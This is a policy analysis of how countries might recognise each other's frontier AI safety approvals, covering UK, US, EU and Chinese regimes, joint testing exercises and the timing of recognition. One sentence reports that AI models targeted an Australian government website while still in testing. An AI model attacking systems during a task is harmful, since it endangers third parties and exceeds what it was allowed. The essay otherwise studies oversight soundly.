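# Recognition of AI safety approvals across jurisdictions and the risk of a race to approval

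## Frontier AI approvals and what it means to recognise one

A country recognises a foreign AI safety approval when it gives legal effect to another country's decision that a model may be released, without repeating the work behind that decision. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Medicines, cars and aircraft have had recognition rules for decades, but frontier AI appears to have no general scheme of this kind. No published work seems to address the situation in which one country has decided on a model and another is still reviewing it. If the first approval counts everywhere, developers and authorities have a reason to hurry. This could lead to a race to approval, in which they compete to obtain or issue a decision first and the quality of the review suffers.

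Suppose a developer wants to sell one new model in three countries. Country A has approved the model. Country B opened its own review two months ago and has not finished. The developer has not applied in country C.

The authority in A (a public body, or a private body with a state licence, that reviews models) started with evaluations, which test what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might measure how often the model breaks into a simulated company network, or how long a persistent user needs to get round a refusal. An evaluation result is not itself permission to release the model, and two authorities can disagree about the release even when they have the same result. A's approval came later, when the authority decided that the developer could release the model, perhaps on condition that the developer monitor customer accounts for signs of hacking.

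That approval may still be open to challenge. A decision is final once it has taken effect and is no longer open to ordinary review or appeal. If a rival or a campaign group in A has three weeks left to appeal, the developer can act on the approval today, but a court may overturn it next month. Some authorities also issue provisional approvals, which take effect before the review is completed or confirmed.

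B and C might now recognise A's work. C could let the developer sell the model based on A's approval alone. It could also accept only A's test results and decide for itself whether to allow the release, which is a narrower form of recognition. If A and C are each obliged to treat the other's work this way, lawyers call it mutual recognition. B is in a harder position because its own review is half finished and may already contain a finding A never made. B could stop and accept A's decision, continue its review, or wait until A's appeal period ends. The definition of recognition does not settle which of these it should do.

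### Why rely on another country's review

Good evaluations are expensive, and few people can run them. The best documented example is the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), the government body that tests frontier models. *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reports that the institute's test suites took thousands of hours to build and that it evaluated 16 models in its first twelve months. Some of the tests are automated question sets. In others, experts on a particular threat test the model themselves. The most laborious resemble randomised controlled trials. Researchers give ordinary people access to the model and measure whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task. If ten countries each ran such a trial on the same model, nine of the trials would mostly repeat the findings of the first.

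The expertise is also unevenly spread. The journalist David Sanger calls the US testing institute "a bit player" and describes its British counterpart as far larger and more powerful (Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). A country with no institute has even more to gain from relying on another country's testing. There seem to be no published estimates of the cost of duplicate frontier testing, so the size of the saving is a guess.

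Delay is easier to quantify. The United States asks developers for up to 30 days with a model before they share it more widely. Three such reviews in sequence would take up to 90 days, and ten would take up to 300. If the reviews ran at the same time, the wait would be only as long as the slowest one, but every authority would need access and staff in the same weeks. Governments care about waits this long. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier American draft reportedly set the window at 90 days. The White House pulled that draft after the president reportedly worried that it would handicap American companies against Chinese ones.

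The first reason to hesitate is that harm from a model crosses borders, so C has a direct stake in how careful A is. Governments and companies that signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) agreed that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AI models targeted an Australian government website, among other systems, while their developers were still testing them.

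This is less clearly a reason for C to refuse recognition. Refusing a foreign medicine keeps it out of a country's pharmacies, but refusing a foreign model only keeps it out of the country's own firms and public offices. A criminal in A can still use the model against C's hospitals, and if the developer publishes the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), people in C can download it. C's own review would therefore fall well short of keeping the danger out, but it would let C control lawful use at home and give it a chance to spot something that A missed and warn A.

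The other worry is that one authority's mistake spreads to every jurisdiction that relies on its approval. Suppose three authorities each have a 10% chance of missing a certain dangerous flaw, independently of one another.

- If all three review the model for themselves, the flawed model enters all three markets with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand.
- If B and C recognise whatever A decides, it enters all three with probability one in ten.

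That is the usual argument against recognition, and it is sound when harm stays within the market that approved the product. When release in one country is enough to harm everyone, separate reviews increase the risk. If each of three independent authorities has a 10% chance of approving the flawed model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% for a single review. Under the worst arrangement, the developer can apply to each country in turn and any one approval counts everywhere, so the flawed model reaches all three markets about 27% of the time. Applying to several countries to get the easiest or fastest approval is called approval shopping.

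These figures deserve little weight. The 10% is invented, and the authorities' independence is doubtful. Ilott and Leung note that other governments use Inspect, the testing platform that the UK institute gives away, so authorities may well miss the same flaws. If they always did, every figure above would become 10% and the extra reviews would add nothing. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that an authority which finds the flaw persuades the others to act. The exercise does show that the case for recognition depends on where the harm falls and how many chances the developer gets, as well as on how good A's authority is.

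### What governments decide today

All of this assumes that A has something called an approval. It is worth checking whether any real country does.

**United Kingdom.** The British institute tests models before release, but it never endorses the safety of a particular model. Ilott and Leung wrote in late 2024 that its tests are not "government safety certificates". The government was then planning to put the institute on a statutory footing, but in September 2026 Mint still described the testing as voluntary. That month the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that it had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the latest model from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic had already made the model available to a set of US organisations, and the White House had asked for American testing to come first. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, from Anthropic's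 rival OpenAI, before its release. Whether the institute had tested a model made no difference to what either company could lawfully do. A foreign authority could use the measurements the institute shares (it withholds some as too sensitive to publish), but the institute grants no approval that the authority could recognise.

**United States.** President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models are "covered frontier models". The order also requires the same agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to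 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The government's access period comes before release to those partners, so it may end well before public release.

The order has no provision for what happens on day 31. It creates no pass or refusal, and no certificate that a developer could show to another government. Its one formal determination is that a model is "covered", which applies to models because they are powerful and is closer to a warning than to a clearance. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The US Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as "stopping short of formal licensing".

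The framework itself is harder to describe because the White House has not published it. Officials completed it by the deadline of 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, which expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. An official confirmed its completion to CBS News for *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but gave no details. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it in *The Many Open Questions*. One of the unknowns is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, country B cannot finish its review. Leaked details come second-hand from The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI*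 (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios. It reports that the framework exempts open-source models, that its rules stay classified, and that company staff face limits on using their own new model during the 30 days.

Several critics think the voluntary label is misleading. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*, posted on 26 June 2026, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and pointed to two events that month. The government had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request. Both events are well attested. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that an export control directive of 12 June blocked non-US citizens from Fable and Mythos, another Anthropic model.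 OpenAI confirmed the GPT-5.6 restriction on 26 June, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that the government vetted the recipients.

In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. By August the Center for American Progress was calling the framework voluntary "in name only" (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave that reading some support when he said that the government's review of Astra was not mandatory, "but we of course did it" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*).

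A contributor to the legal journal Just Security argues, against the critics, that the administration could not have created a permit system without a statute, that the order invokes none, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt to run one. Both accounts can be true, because a company may feel that it has no choice even if the government has issued no binding decision. The practical pressure probably matters more to a developer planning a launch, but the legal point matters more to country C. Recognition gives effect to another state's legal act, and if a company holds back because an official telephoned, there is no such act for C to recognise. The June directive against Fable was a legal act, but it used export control law to restrict who could have the model, so C could hardly treat the lifting of that restriction as a finding that the model is safe.

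American policy moved further from formal approval in the autumn. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord that the president and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies volunteered for internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, and the president described the arrangement as self-policing. On 4 October he added a federal task force, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Sanger contrasts this approach with the rules for medicines and aircraft, whose manufacturers may not approve their own products. He observes that developers need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models they build in it.

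**European Union.** The EU has the most developed public powers of the four, but it also allows models onto the market without prior approval. Under the AI Act of 2024, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Articles 91 to 93 allow the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These are powers to intervene, and the fact that the Commission has not yet objected to a model does not mean it has approved it.

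CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier models, including six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and a proposal from Anthropic. Four duties recur throughout: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks, and take measures against them. A developer can fulfil all four without an authority's approval. The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the state laws do, but CSIS notes that even the EU's AI Act does not require third-party evaluation.

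**China.** In October 2026 The News International ran the headline *China clears DeepSeek and MiniMax for global AI deployment*, and reported that the two Chinese developers had completed registration and secured approval to deploy and open-source their models abroad. That looks like exactly the thing country A has in the example. The rules behind it have a different purpose. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only under licence, and it required exporters to register any such export in the meantime. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, read the draft closely. It would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, weights included, if the model passes any one of three thresholds:

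- at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached;
- at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had;
- a place in the global top ten on some public measure of performance.

The registration form covers the recipient, the technology code, the end use and the grade of secrecy. ChinaTalk describes the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. The draft mentions safety performance only as one of the rankings in which a top-ten place brings a model under control, so a model could need a licence because it ranks highly on safety. A DeepSeek registration therefore shows that Beijing does not object to the technology being exported, but has no bearing on whether the model is fit for use in the importing country.

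ChinaTalk points out that the draft also gives developers with large models on the way a reason to hurry and publish them before the rules become final, because the controls would not cover technology that is already public.

### What a scheme would have to define first

The newest international text is the Paris Call, which nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The full version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent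 national authorities". That phrase is about recognising standards, and no clause obliges a signatory to accept another's decision about a model.

The commitments are also non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but the governments of the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not. Comparable test results would still be useful to B and C, whether or not a treaty follows.

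Suppose that A is the United States and that C has promised to recognise American approvals. C knows that OpenAI released Astra after an American government review. Because the process is classified, C does not know which tests the reviewers ran, what result would have troubled them, or whether they had reservations. The order's benchmarking concerns cyber capabilities, so C could not assume that anyone had looked at biological weapons. C would be inferring an approval from the fact that nobody stopped the launch.

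The drafters of a recognition scheme could require a formal, written decision. That would be the clearest rule, but almost nothing would qualify for now. The British institute refuses to issue such decisions, and the EU has no procedure for them before release. According to Just Security, the US government could not require developers to obtain one unless it invoked authority under an existing statute or Congress passed a new law. If the drafters instead counted a completed review without objection, some reviews would qualify, but the scheme would be treating official silence as a judgment about safety. The drafters might also decide that the scheme should recognise prohibitions. The firmest legal measures in this survey are restrictions: the June directive on Fable and the Commission's power to order a recall. A scheme limited to approvals would give B and C no duty even to take notice of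 them.

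## What can be recognised: tests, assessors, decisions or whole regimes

Hardly any government issues formal approvals for frontier models, so a country that wants to rely on foreign work usually has to accept something else. Country C has several options, and the broader ones require more trust. It could accept one of country A's test results. It could accept that a particular laboratory in A is competent, and then take whatever that laboratory produces. It could accept A's decision to release one model, or A's whole system of rules and supervision, including decisions that A has not made yet.

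| What C accepts | What C has to trust | What C still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | The measurement is right and applies to the model on sale in C | Judges the risk and decides |
| An assessor's competence | The assessor will keep testing properly, including on models that do not exist yet | Sets the requirements that the assessor applies |
| A decision on one model | A's evidence, A's reading of it, and A's view of how much risk is acceptable | Watches for problems after release |
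| A whole regime | All of the above for every future model, and A's willingness to enforce its rules | Reviews the regime from time to time |

### Test results

Government laboratories have run three joint testing exercises through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Only the first seems to have produced scores that outsiders can compare across laboratories.

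In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights are public. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams met weekly, recorded their settings and used two testing platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. They chose easy public tests because they wanted to study the process of joint testing rather than to learn more about the model.

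One test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The model scored 96.4% in the American laboratory, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the differences to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's output and how long they let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

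The gap was wider on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time tuning their instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. Each score is correct for its set-up. Before C can accept a score like this from A, the two have to agree how hard testers should work to get the best performance out of a model. This matters a good deal for tests of hacking ability, because a serious attacker will also work hard to get the most out of the model.

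The second exercise, in early 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third exercise was much larger and moved from chat to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both of its strands. One covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore's institute ran the main tests, and other institutes then scored the records in their own languages. This strand therefore shows how well people agree when they score the same run, but not whether a second laboratory's run would match it. The larger of the two models passed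 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one 23%.

A foreign authority could easily misread those figures. Some tasks were malicious requests, which the model passed by refusing. Others were harmless, and the model failed those if it refused or used the tools clumsily. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because of execution errors. A 46% pass rate therefore does not mean that the model did harm in the other 54% of tasks. The French team concluded that readers should look at pass rates separately for each kind of task.

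The Canadian team's results in Farsi could mislead for a different reason. The models often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because their tools kept failing. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it. A result like that goes out of date quickly, so C would need to know how old it is.

The scoring was also inconsistent. The scorers disagreed about whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it is harmful. Seah and colleagues also used two other models to score every run. One model's scores differed from the human scores in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23 to 41%. If A scores with software and C scores with people, the same runs will yield different results. The larger model's English pass rate is given as 57.1% in the Canadian appendix and 60% in the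 French one. Each model was also run only once in each language. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, a pass rate near 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so two laboratories could differ by several points by chance.

The other strand tested hacking. The British institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 40 puzzles from a set called Cybench and 79 from an easier set called Intercode, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that only these three members ran the tests.

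Many of the changes had little effect. Raising the amount of text the model could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Taking away one of the tools lowered scores only slightly, because the models usually reached the same function through another tool. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had almost no effect on Model F, but Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The closing list of findings swaps the two labels and attributes the decline to Model F, so an authority that relied on it would adjust the wrong model.

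Faults in the test environment may matter most for recognition. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file that did not exist, and four of the ten attempts failed for that reason. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, which a stronger model might have found. But a broken environment lowers the score, and in a hacking test a lower score makes a model look safer than it is. C would accept that error along with the result and could not detect it from the score alone.

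For a result to transfer, C needs to know at least four things about how A got it.

- **The version.** A developer can change a model after the test and keep the name. The pilot teams also list compression of the weights and the choice of hardware among the things that may move a score.
- **The tools.** A model with a command line and a working internet connection can do things that the same model cannot do in a chat window. If companies in C will give it more tools than A's testers did, A's result describes a weaker product.
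- **The prompts.** The SQuAD scores show what tuning can do. In the hacking tests, by contrast, two alternative prompts brought no improvement, so C cannot assume that more elaborate instructions always bring out more ability.
- **The depth of access.** In the fraud strand the scorers read the whole record of each run, including the model's written reasoning before each use of a tool. An authority that sees only final answers cannot repeat that scoring. Similarly, a test with the developer's safeguards switched off measures what the model could do in a thief's hands, while a test through an ordinary customer account measures the product. C may need both.

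Recognition of test results could work despite these problems. The three pilot teams brought their maths scores to within two points of each other once they could read each other's code. But they had an open model and a test with known answers, and they were willing to share everything. With a closed model and a secret test, C would have to trust a good deal that it couldn't check.

Governments are working on shared methods that would help with recognition. In October 2026 the United Kingdom and Canada renewed their 2024 AI partnership, according to an announcement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. They plan interoperable standards to enable "recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Neither country has undertaken to accept the other's decisions about a model.

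### Assessors

C could check once that the laboratory is good instead of examining each result. Product regulators have long worked this way with conformity assessment bodies, which are laboratories or certifiers that check whether a product meets legal requirements. The EU calls the ones it has authorised "notified bodies".

The EU's AI Act lets a body established under the law of a non-EU country do the work of a notified body on two conditions (European Commission, *Article 39*). The EU must have concluded an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The preamble justifies this by citing the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, and concludes that the location of a competent assessor should not matter (European Commission, *Recital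 127*). The Commission is supposed to pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

If the EU concluded such an agreement with Canada, each side would usually name the bodies in its own territory that it vouches for. A body on Canada's list could then test a Canadian manufacturer's product against *European* rules, and the EU would treat the certificate as if a body in Europe had issued it. Each side would normally keep the right to challenge a body whose work it doubts. The two sets of rules could remain different. The EU would be relying on Canadian competence, without having to judge whether Canadian law is strict enough.

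Assessors need different skills for different jobs. A body that is good at auditing a company's paperwork may be poor at testing its product by trying to attack it. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of assessment procedure changes the requirements that an assessor must meet.

Both provisions concern high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for sensitive uses such as biometric identification or recruitment. The Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which does not require approval before release. A Canadian body authorised under Article 39 might one day certify a high-risk product that contains a frontier model. The certificate would cover the product in its intended use, but would not address whether the developer should have released the model.

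The method could still be used for frontier models. In electrical engineering, the International Electrotechnical Commission runs peer reviews among its assessment bodies and forbids countries to repeat each other's tests. The AI institutes' pilot was a crude version of such a review, because three laboratories measured the same thing and then explained their differences. But it covered maths and reading, and an institute that can run a maths test may not know how to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A useful review would have to include tests for dangerous capabilities, which governments are least willing to share.

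*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a bolder version that gives the assessor a larger role. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, then license private regulators and audit them against those outcomes. Companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules, monitor the company and be able to penalise it. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.

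A private regulator could hold licences in many countries at once. If country C wants the same outcomes as country A, it can license the same firm or recognise a common standard that the firm has tested in A. C can also ask for something unusual, but it may have to pay more or do the work itself. This arrangement would suit a country with money but no institute of its own.

The proposal also divides the labour sensibly between governments and private regulators. Hadfield and Clark object to leaving AI standards to engineers because many of the questions are about values. A private institute could write safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836 without consulting voters because everybody agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what counts as a discriminatory hiring tool. Under their scheme, governments would answer the questions about values, and private regulators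 would compete to find the best technical methods. It is less certain that the regulators would compete on quality, because each regulated company chooses which one to pay.

### Decisions on one model

When C recognises A's decision about a model, it accepts A's evidence and A's interpretation of that evidence. It also accepts A's judgement of how much risk the benefits justify, which has nothing to do with how good A's laboratories are.

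In aviation, a shared minimum standard makes it tolerable to rely on another country's approval. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) quotes a provision of Chinese law that recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the rules behind them are at least as strict as the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air transport. China can therefore accept a certificate for an aircraft it has never inspected. Frontier AI has no such minimum, and the Paris Call does not set one.

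Conditional approvals raise a further difficulty. Suppose A approves a model provided that the developer monitors customer accounts for signs of hacking. A can check that the developer does this in A. If C recognises the approval, it has to decide whether the condition also applies in C, and who checks the accounts of customers there. If nobody does, C has accepted a more lenient approval than the one A gave.

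### Whole regimes

The clearest legal texts on equivalence for frontier AI come from three American states. California, New York and Illinois each have a frontier AI law that lets a developer follow a federal standard in place of part of the state's own. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes a common procedure. A state agency named in the state's law designates a federal law, regulation or piece of guidance as an acceptable substitute. The federal requirements must generally be "substantially equivalent to, or more stringent than," the state's. A developer then files a declaration that it intends to rely on the federal standard, and it counts as complying with the corresponding state duties for as long as it complies with the federal ones.

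A developer that breaks the federal standard also breaks state law, so the state gives up its own version of the rule but can still punish violations. This may be the most useful feature of the clauses for other countries. A country that accepts a foreign rule often worries that the foreign authority will be slow to enforce it, but under these clauses the state can act without waiting for the federal authority.

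In California and New York, the clause covers only the duty to report critical safety incidents. Illinois goes much further by also applying it to the duties concerning a developer's safety framework and to the state's requirement for independent third-party audits. Two reporting rules are fairly easy to compare, since each has a list of incidents, a deadline and a recipient. To find two audit rules equivalent, the Illinois agency would have to judge which auditors the federal rule allows and how thorough their audits are, so it would in effect be recognising assessors as well.

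The state clauses that accept federal compliance have had little to apply to so far, because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and unpublished, so a state agency would have very little to compare. The states' motives are also partly defensive. Federal law can displace conflicting state law even when Congress does not say so, and accepting federal compliance reduces the potential for conflict. So the clauses are weak evidence that regulators trust one another.

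Their drafting could still be adapted for use between countries. A country could replace "federal" with "foreign" and keep most of the structure: designation by its own agency, an election by the developer, and liability at home for a breach. It would have to add a provision for sharing incident reports. A developer could satisfy the rule by reporting to A's authority, but C requires reports so that it can learn about incidents, so recognising A's reporting rule is useful to C only if A passes the reports on.

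The American clauses also show that "recognising a regime" is usually a loose description. The states accept federal law one duty at a time, and so far only for the duties they have listed. Trager and colleagues come closer to recognising whole regimes by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave firms and individual models to domestic regulators. It would check whether a country has written the international standards into its law and can reliably enforce them. They model the enforcement check on the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, which assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their statutes.

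Participating countries would use trade to put pressure on uncertified jurisdictions. They would ban imports of goods produced at any stage with AI from those jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. In the stronger version, a country must adopt these bans to be certified itself. International punishment usually fails because each government would like another to bear the cost, and this rule makes punishment the default. However, the stronger version could collapse if a few large markets left. In the shorter *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start with a very partial consensus on minimum standards.

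The proposal is attractive to countries like C that have no institute. The new organization could monitor firms at a government's request, and that government would keep the power to impose penalties. A small country could then qualify for certification without building a laboratory.

Even if A were certified, C would not have to accept every model that A clears. In aviation, which the proposal follows closely, many countries treat the ICAO standards as a minimum and add requirements of their own. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether other countries can supervise their airlines, and it can keep a country's airlines out. In 2015 the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner from there crashed in the Sinai desert. Countries in an AI certification scheme would presumably want the same freedom, so C would accept A's decisions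 by default but could reject them.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge some of the obstacles: powerful states have different interests in AI, some might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets, and software is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. Their example of a licensing threshold, 10²⁴ computing operations, is already outdated. The Chinese export rules drafted in October 2026 start at 10²⁶, which is 100 times higher.

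The United States looks like the harder problem today. Its main arrangements for frontier models are voluntary and secret, so it would probably fail certification under the proposal's own criteria. The other members would then have to ban goods that contain American AI. Few governments seem likely to do that, and a certifying body that exempted the country with the leading developers would have little value.

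### The same evidence, two decisions

Suppose most of this works, and C fully accepts the result when A's institute tests a model. If A then approves the model and C refuses it, has C broken its promise to recognise A's work?

Two countries can agree on every fact about a model and still make different decisions about approving it. Let *p* be the probability that releasing the model leads to a serious attack in a given year, *L* the loss from such an attack, and *V* the yearly benefit of having the model. A simple rule is to approve when *p* × *L* is less than *V*. Suppose countries A and C both put *p* at 2% and *L* at 100, in any common unit, so the expected loss is 2. If A values the benefits at 5, it approves the model. If C values them at 1 because few of its companies would use the model, it refuses. C could also value the benefits at 5 and still refuse because its hospitals run old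 software and an attack there would cause a loss of 300, which makes the expected loss 6.

Even this overstates what a test provides, because a test produces only a score and the authority must estimate *p* from it. In the third exercise, Model E solved about 10% of the Cybench puzzles, and there seems to be no accepted way to convert such a figure into attacks per year. C can accept the score, as recognition of the test requires, and still think A underestimates the risk it implies.

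Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that sets thresholds of this sort. A generative model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. A model that refuses 96% of the first group would meet the Chinese threshold but fail in a country that required 99%. That country might also object to the list of questions, which reflects what the Chinese government does not want people to ask.

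Often the threshold is hidden in the result. In the third exercise, scorers looking at the same record of one run disagreed about sending a patient's data to a doctor. They disagreed about how much disclosure is acceptable, but a foreign reader would have seen only a "pass" or a "fail". The counting method can hide a similar choice. On 57% of the Intercode puzzles, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. An authority worried about persistent attackers would count all of those puzzles as solved, while one interested in typical behaviour would take the average. If C wants A's evidence without A's attitude to risk, it should ask for the records and the separate counts, and make the final judgement itself.

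C can sometimes learn more from the decision if it knows how strict A is. Suppose A tolerates more risk than C but is otherwise alike. C then learns little from A's approval, because C might refuse a model that A would approve. A's refusal is more informative, because a model too dangerous for A is also too dangerous for C. If A is stricter, the reverse holds, and C can safely adopt its approvals. The American states follow this logic when they accept federal rules that are equivalent or more stringent. The logic fails when A is stricter than C about some risks, such as biological weapons, and laxer about others, such as hacking, which is probably the normal case.

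A's release strengthens the case for recognition because it already exposes C to criminals in A. The *p* that matters to C is therefore only the additional risk from allowing lawful use in C, which may be small. C could reasonably approve a model that it would have refused if asked first, and it would still be making its own decision.

When C recognises the evidence, it gives up the right to dispute the measurement made by A's laboratory. If it refuses the model, it has to say that its hospitals are more exposed or that it wants a lower level of risk. A developer could then point to an older model with the same score that C had allowed, and ask what has changed. This makes it harder for an authority to use safety as a pretext for protecting a domestic company. But it depends on C receiving the evidence, which a classified American review would not supply.

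## Whether recognition should wait for a final decision

If country C is willing to accept country A's approval of a model, it still has to decide when that approval is firm enough to rely on. An authority rarely reaches a final decision in one step. It circulates a draft, may allow early release, attaches conditions, and then waits to see whether anyone challenges the decision in court. C could accept the result at any of these points.

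### What can still change at each stage

A's authority might take a frontier model through five stages, though real authorities skip some of them or merge two into one.

An approval authority's experts first test the model and write a draft opinion recommending approval. The official or committee with the power to decide has not yet done so, and could in principle still change everything. But they usually can't repeat the technical work, so late changes probably concern the terms of release more often than the findings.

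If A's approval is provisional, the body that has yet to confirm it may refuse. It may also ask for changes, which would alter the product while people are using it.

When A grants a conditional approval, it has made its decision, but the developer must still meet the conditions. For example, A might approve a model on condition that the developer finishes a study of biological misuse within six months. The study could produce unfavorable results, or the developer could fail to deliver it.

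On appeal, a court could still annul an unconditional approval or send it back to the authority. Judges often look at whether the authority followed the right procedure and had the power to act, so an annulment may have little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

A decision is final once one kind of legal challenge to it is over. The authority can usually still suspend or withdraw the decision if a new danger appears, and the developer can still change the model.

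### The case for waiting

The argument for waiting has three premises: authorities reverse early decisions more often than final ones, a reversal is disruptive once the model has been released, and nobody can recall published weights. If all three hold, C should recognise only final decisions.

The first premise is close to true by definition, since a decision with two stages left has two more chances to change. Nobody seems to know how much more often early approvals of AI products are reversed than final ones, because there appears to be no published comparison and there are hardly any frontier approvals to count. Changes can also make an approval less strict. If the developer successfully appeals against a condition, C would have had the more cautious version by recognising the approval early.

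How much damage a reversed approval causes depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer hosts the model, running it on its own computers for customers to use over the internet, the developer can switch it off. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable. When access ends, companies lose the products they built on the model, and malware already written with it stays in circulation, but most of the damage stops growing.

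The premise about weights is correct, and recalls are hard even with physical goods. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, describes a liquid medicine for strep throat that an American company shipped in 633 crates in 1937. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and retrieved the 234 gallons that remained, but more than 100 people died. An authority could not retrieve published weights this way, because everyone who downloads them can make perfect copies.

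However, this premise matters much more to A than to C, because once the weights are published in A, people in C can download them regardless of what C has decided. A rule about waiting therefore has to bind the country where the weights would be published first.

A rough calculation shows how much the case for waiting depends on the form of release. Let *q* be the probability that A reverses its decision for safety reasons while C would be waiting, *D* the damage C would suffer from having allowed the model in the meantime, *B* the monthly benefit of having the model, and *T* the number of months C would wait. Waiting is worthwhile if *q* × *D* is greater than *B* × *T*. If *q* is 5%, *B* is 1 and the appeal takes six months, waiting forgoes a benefit of 6, so it is worthwhile only if *D* is greater than 120.

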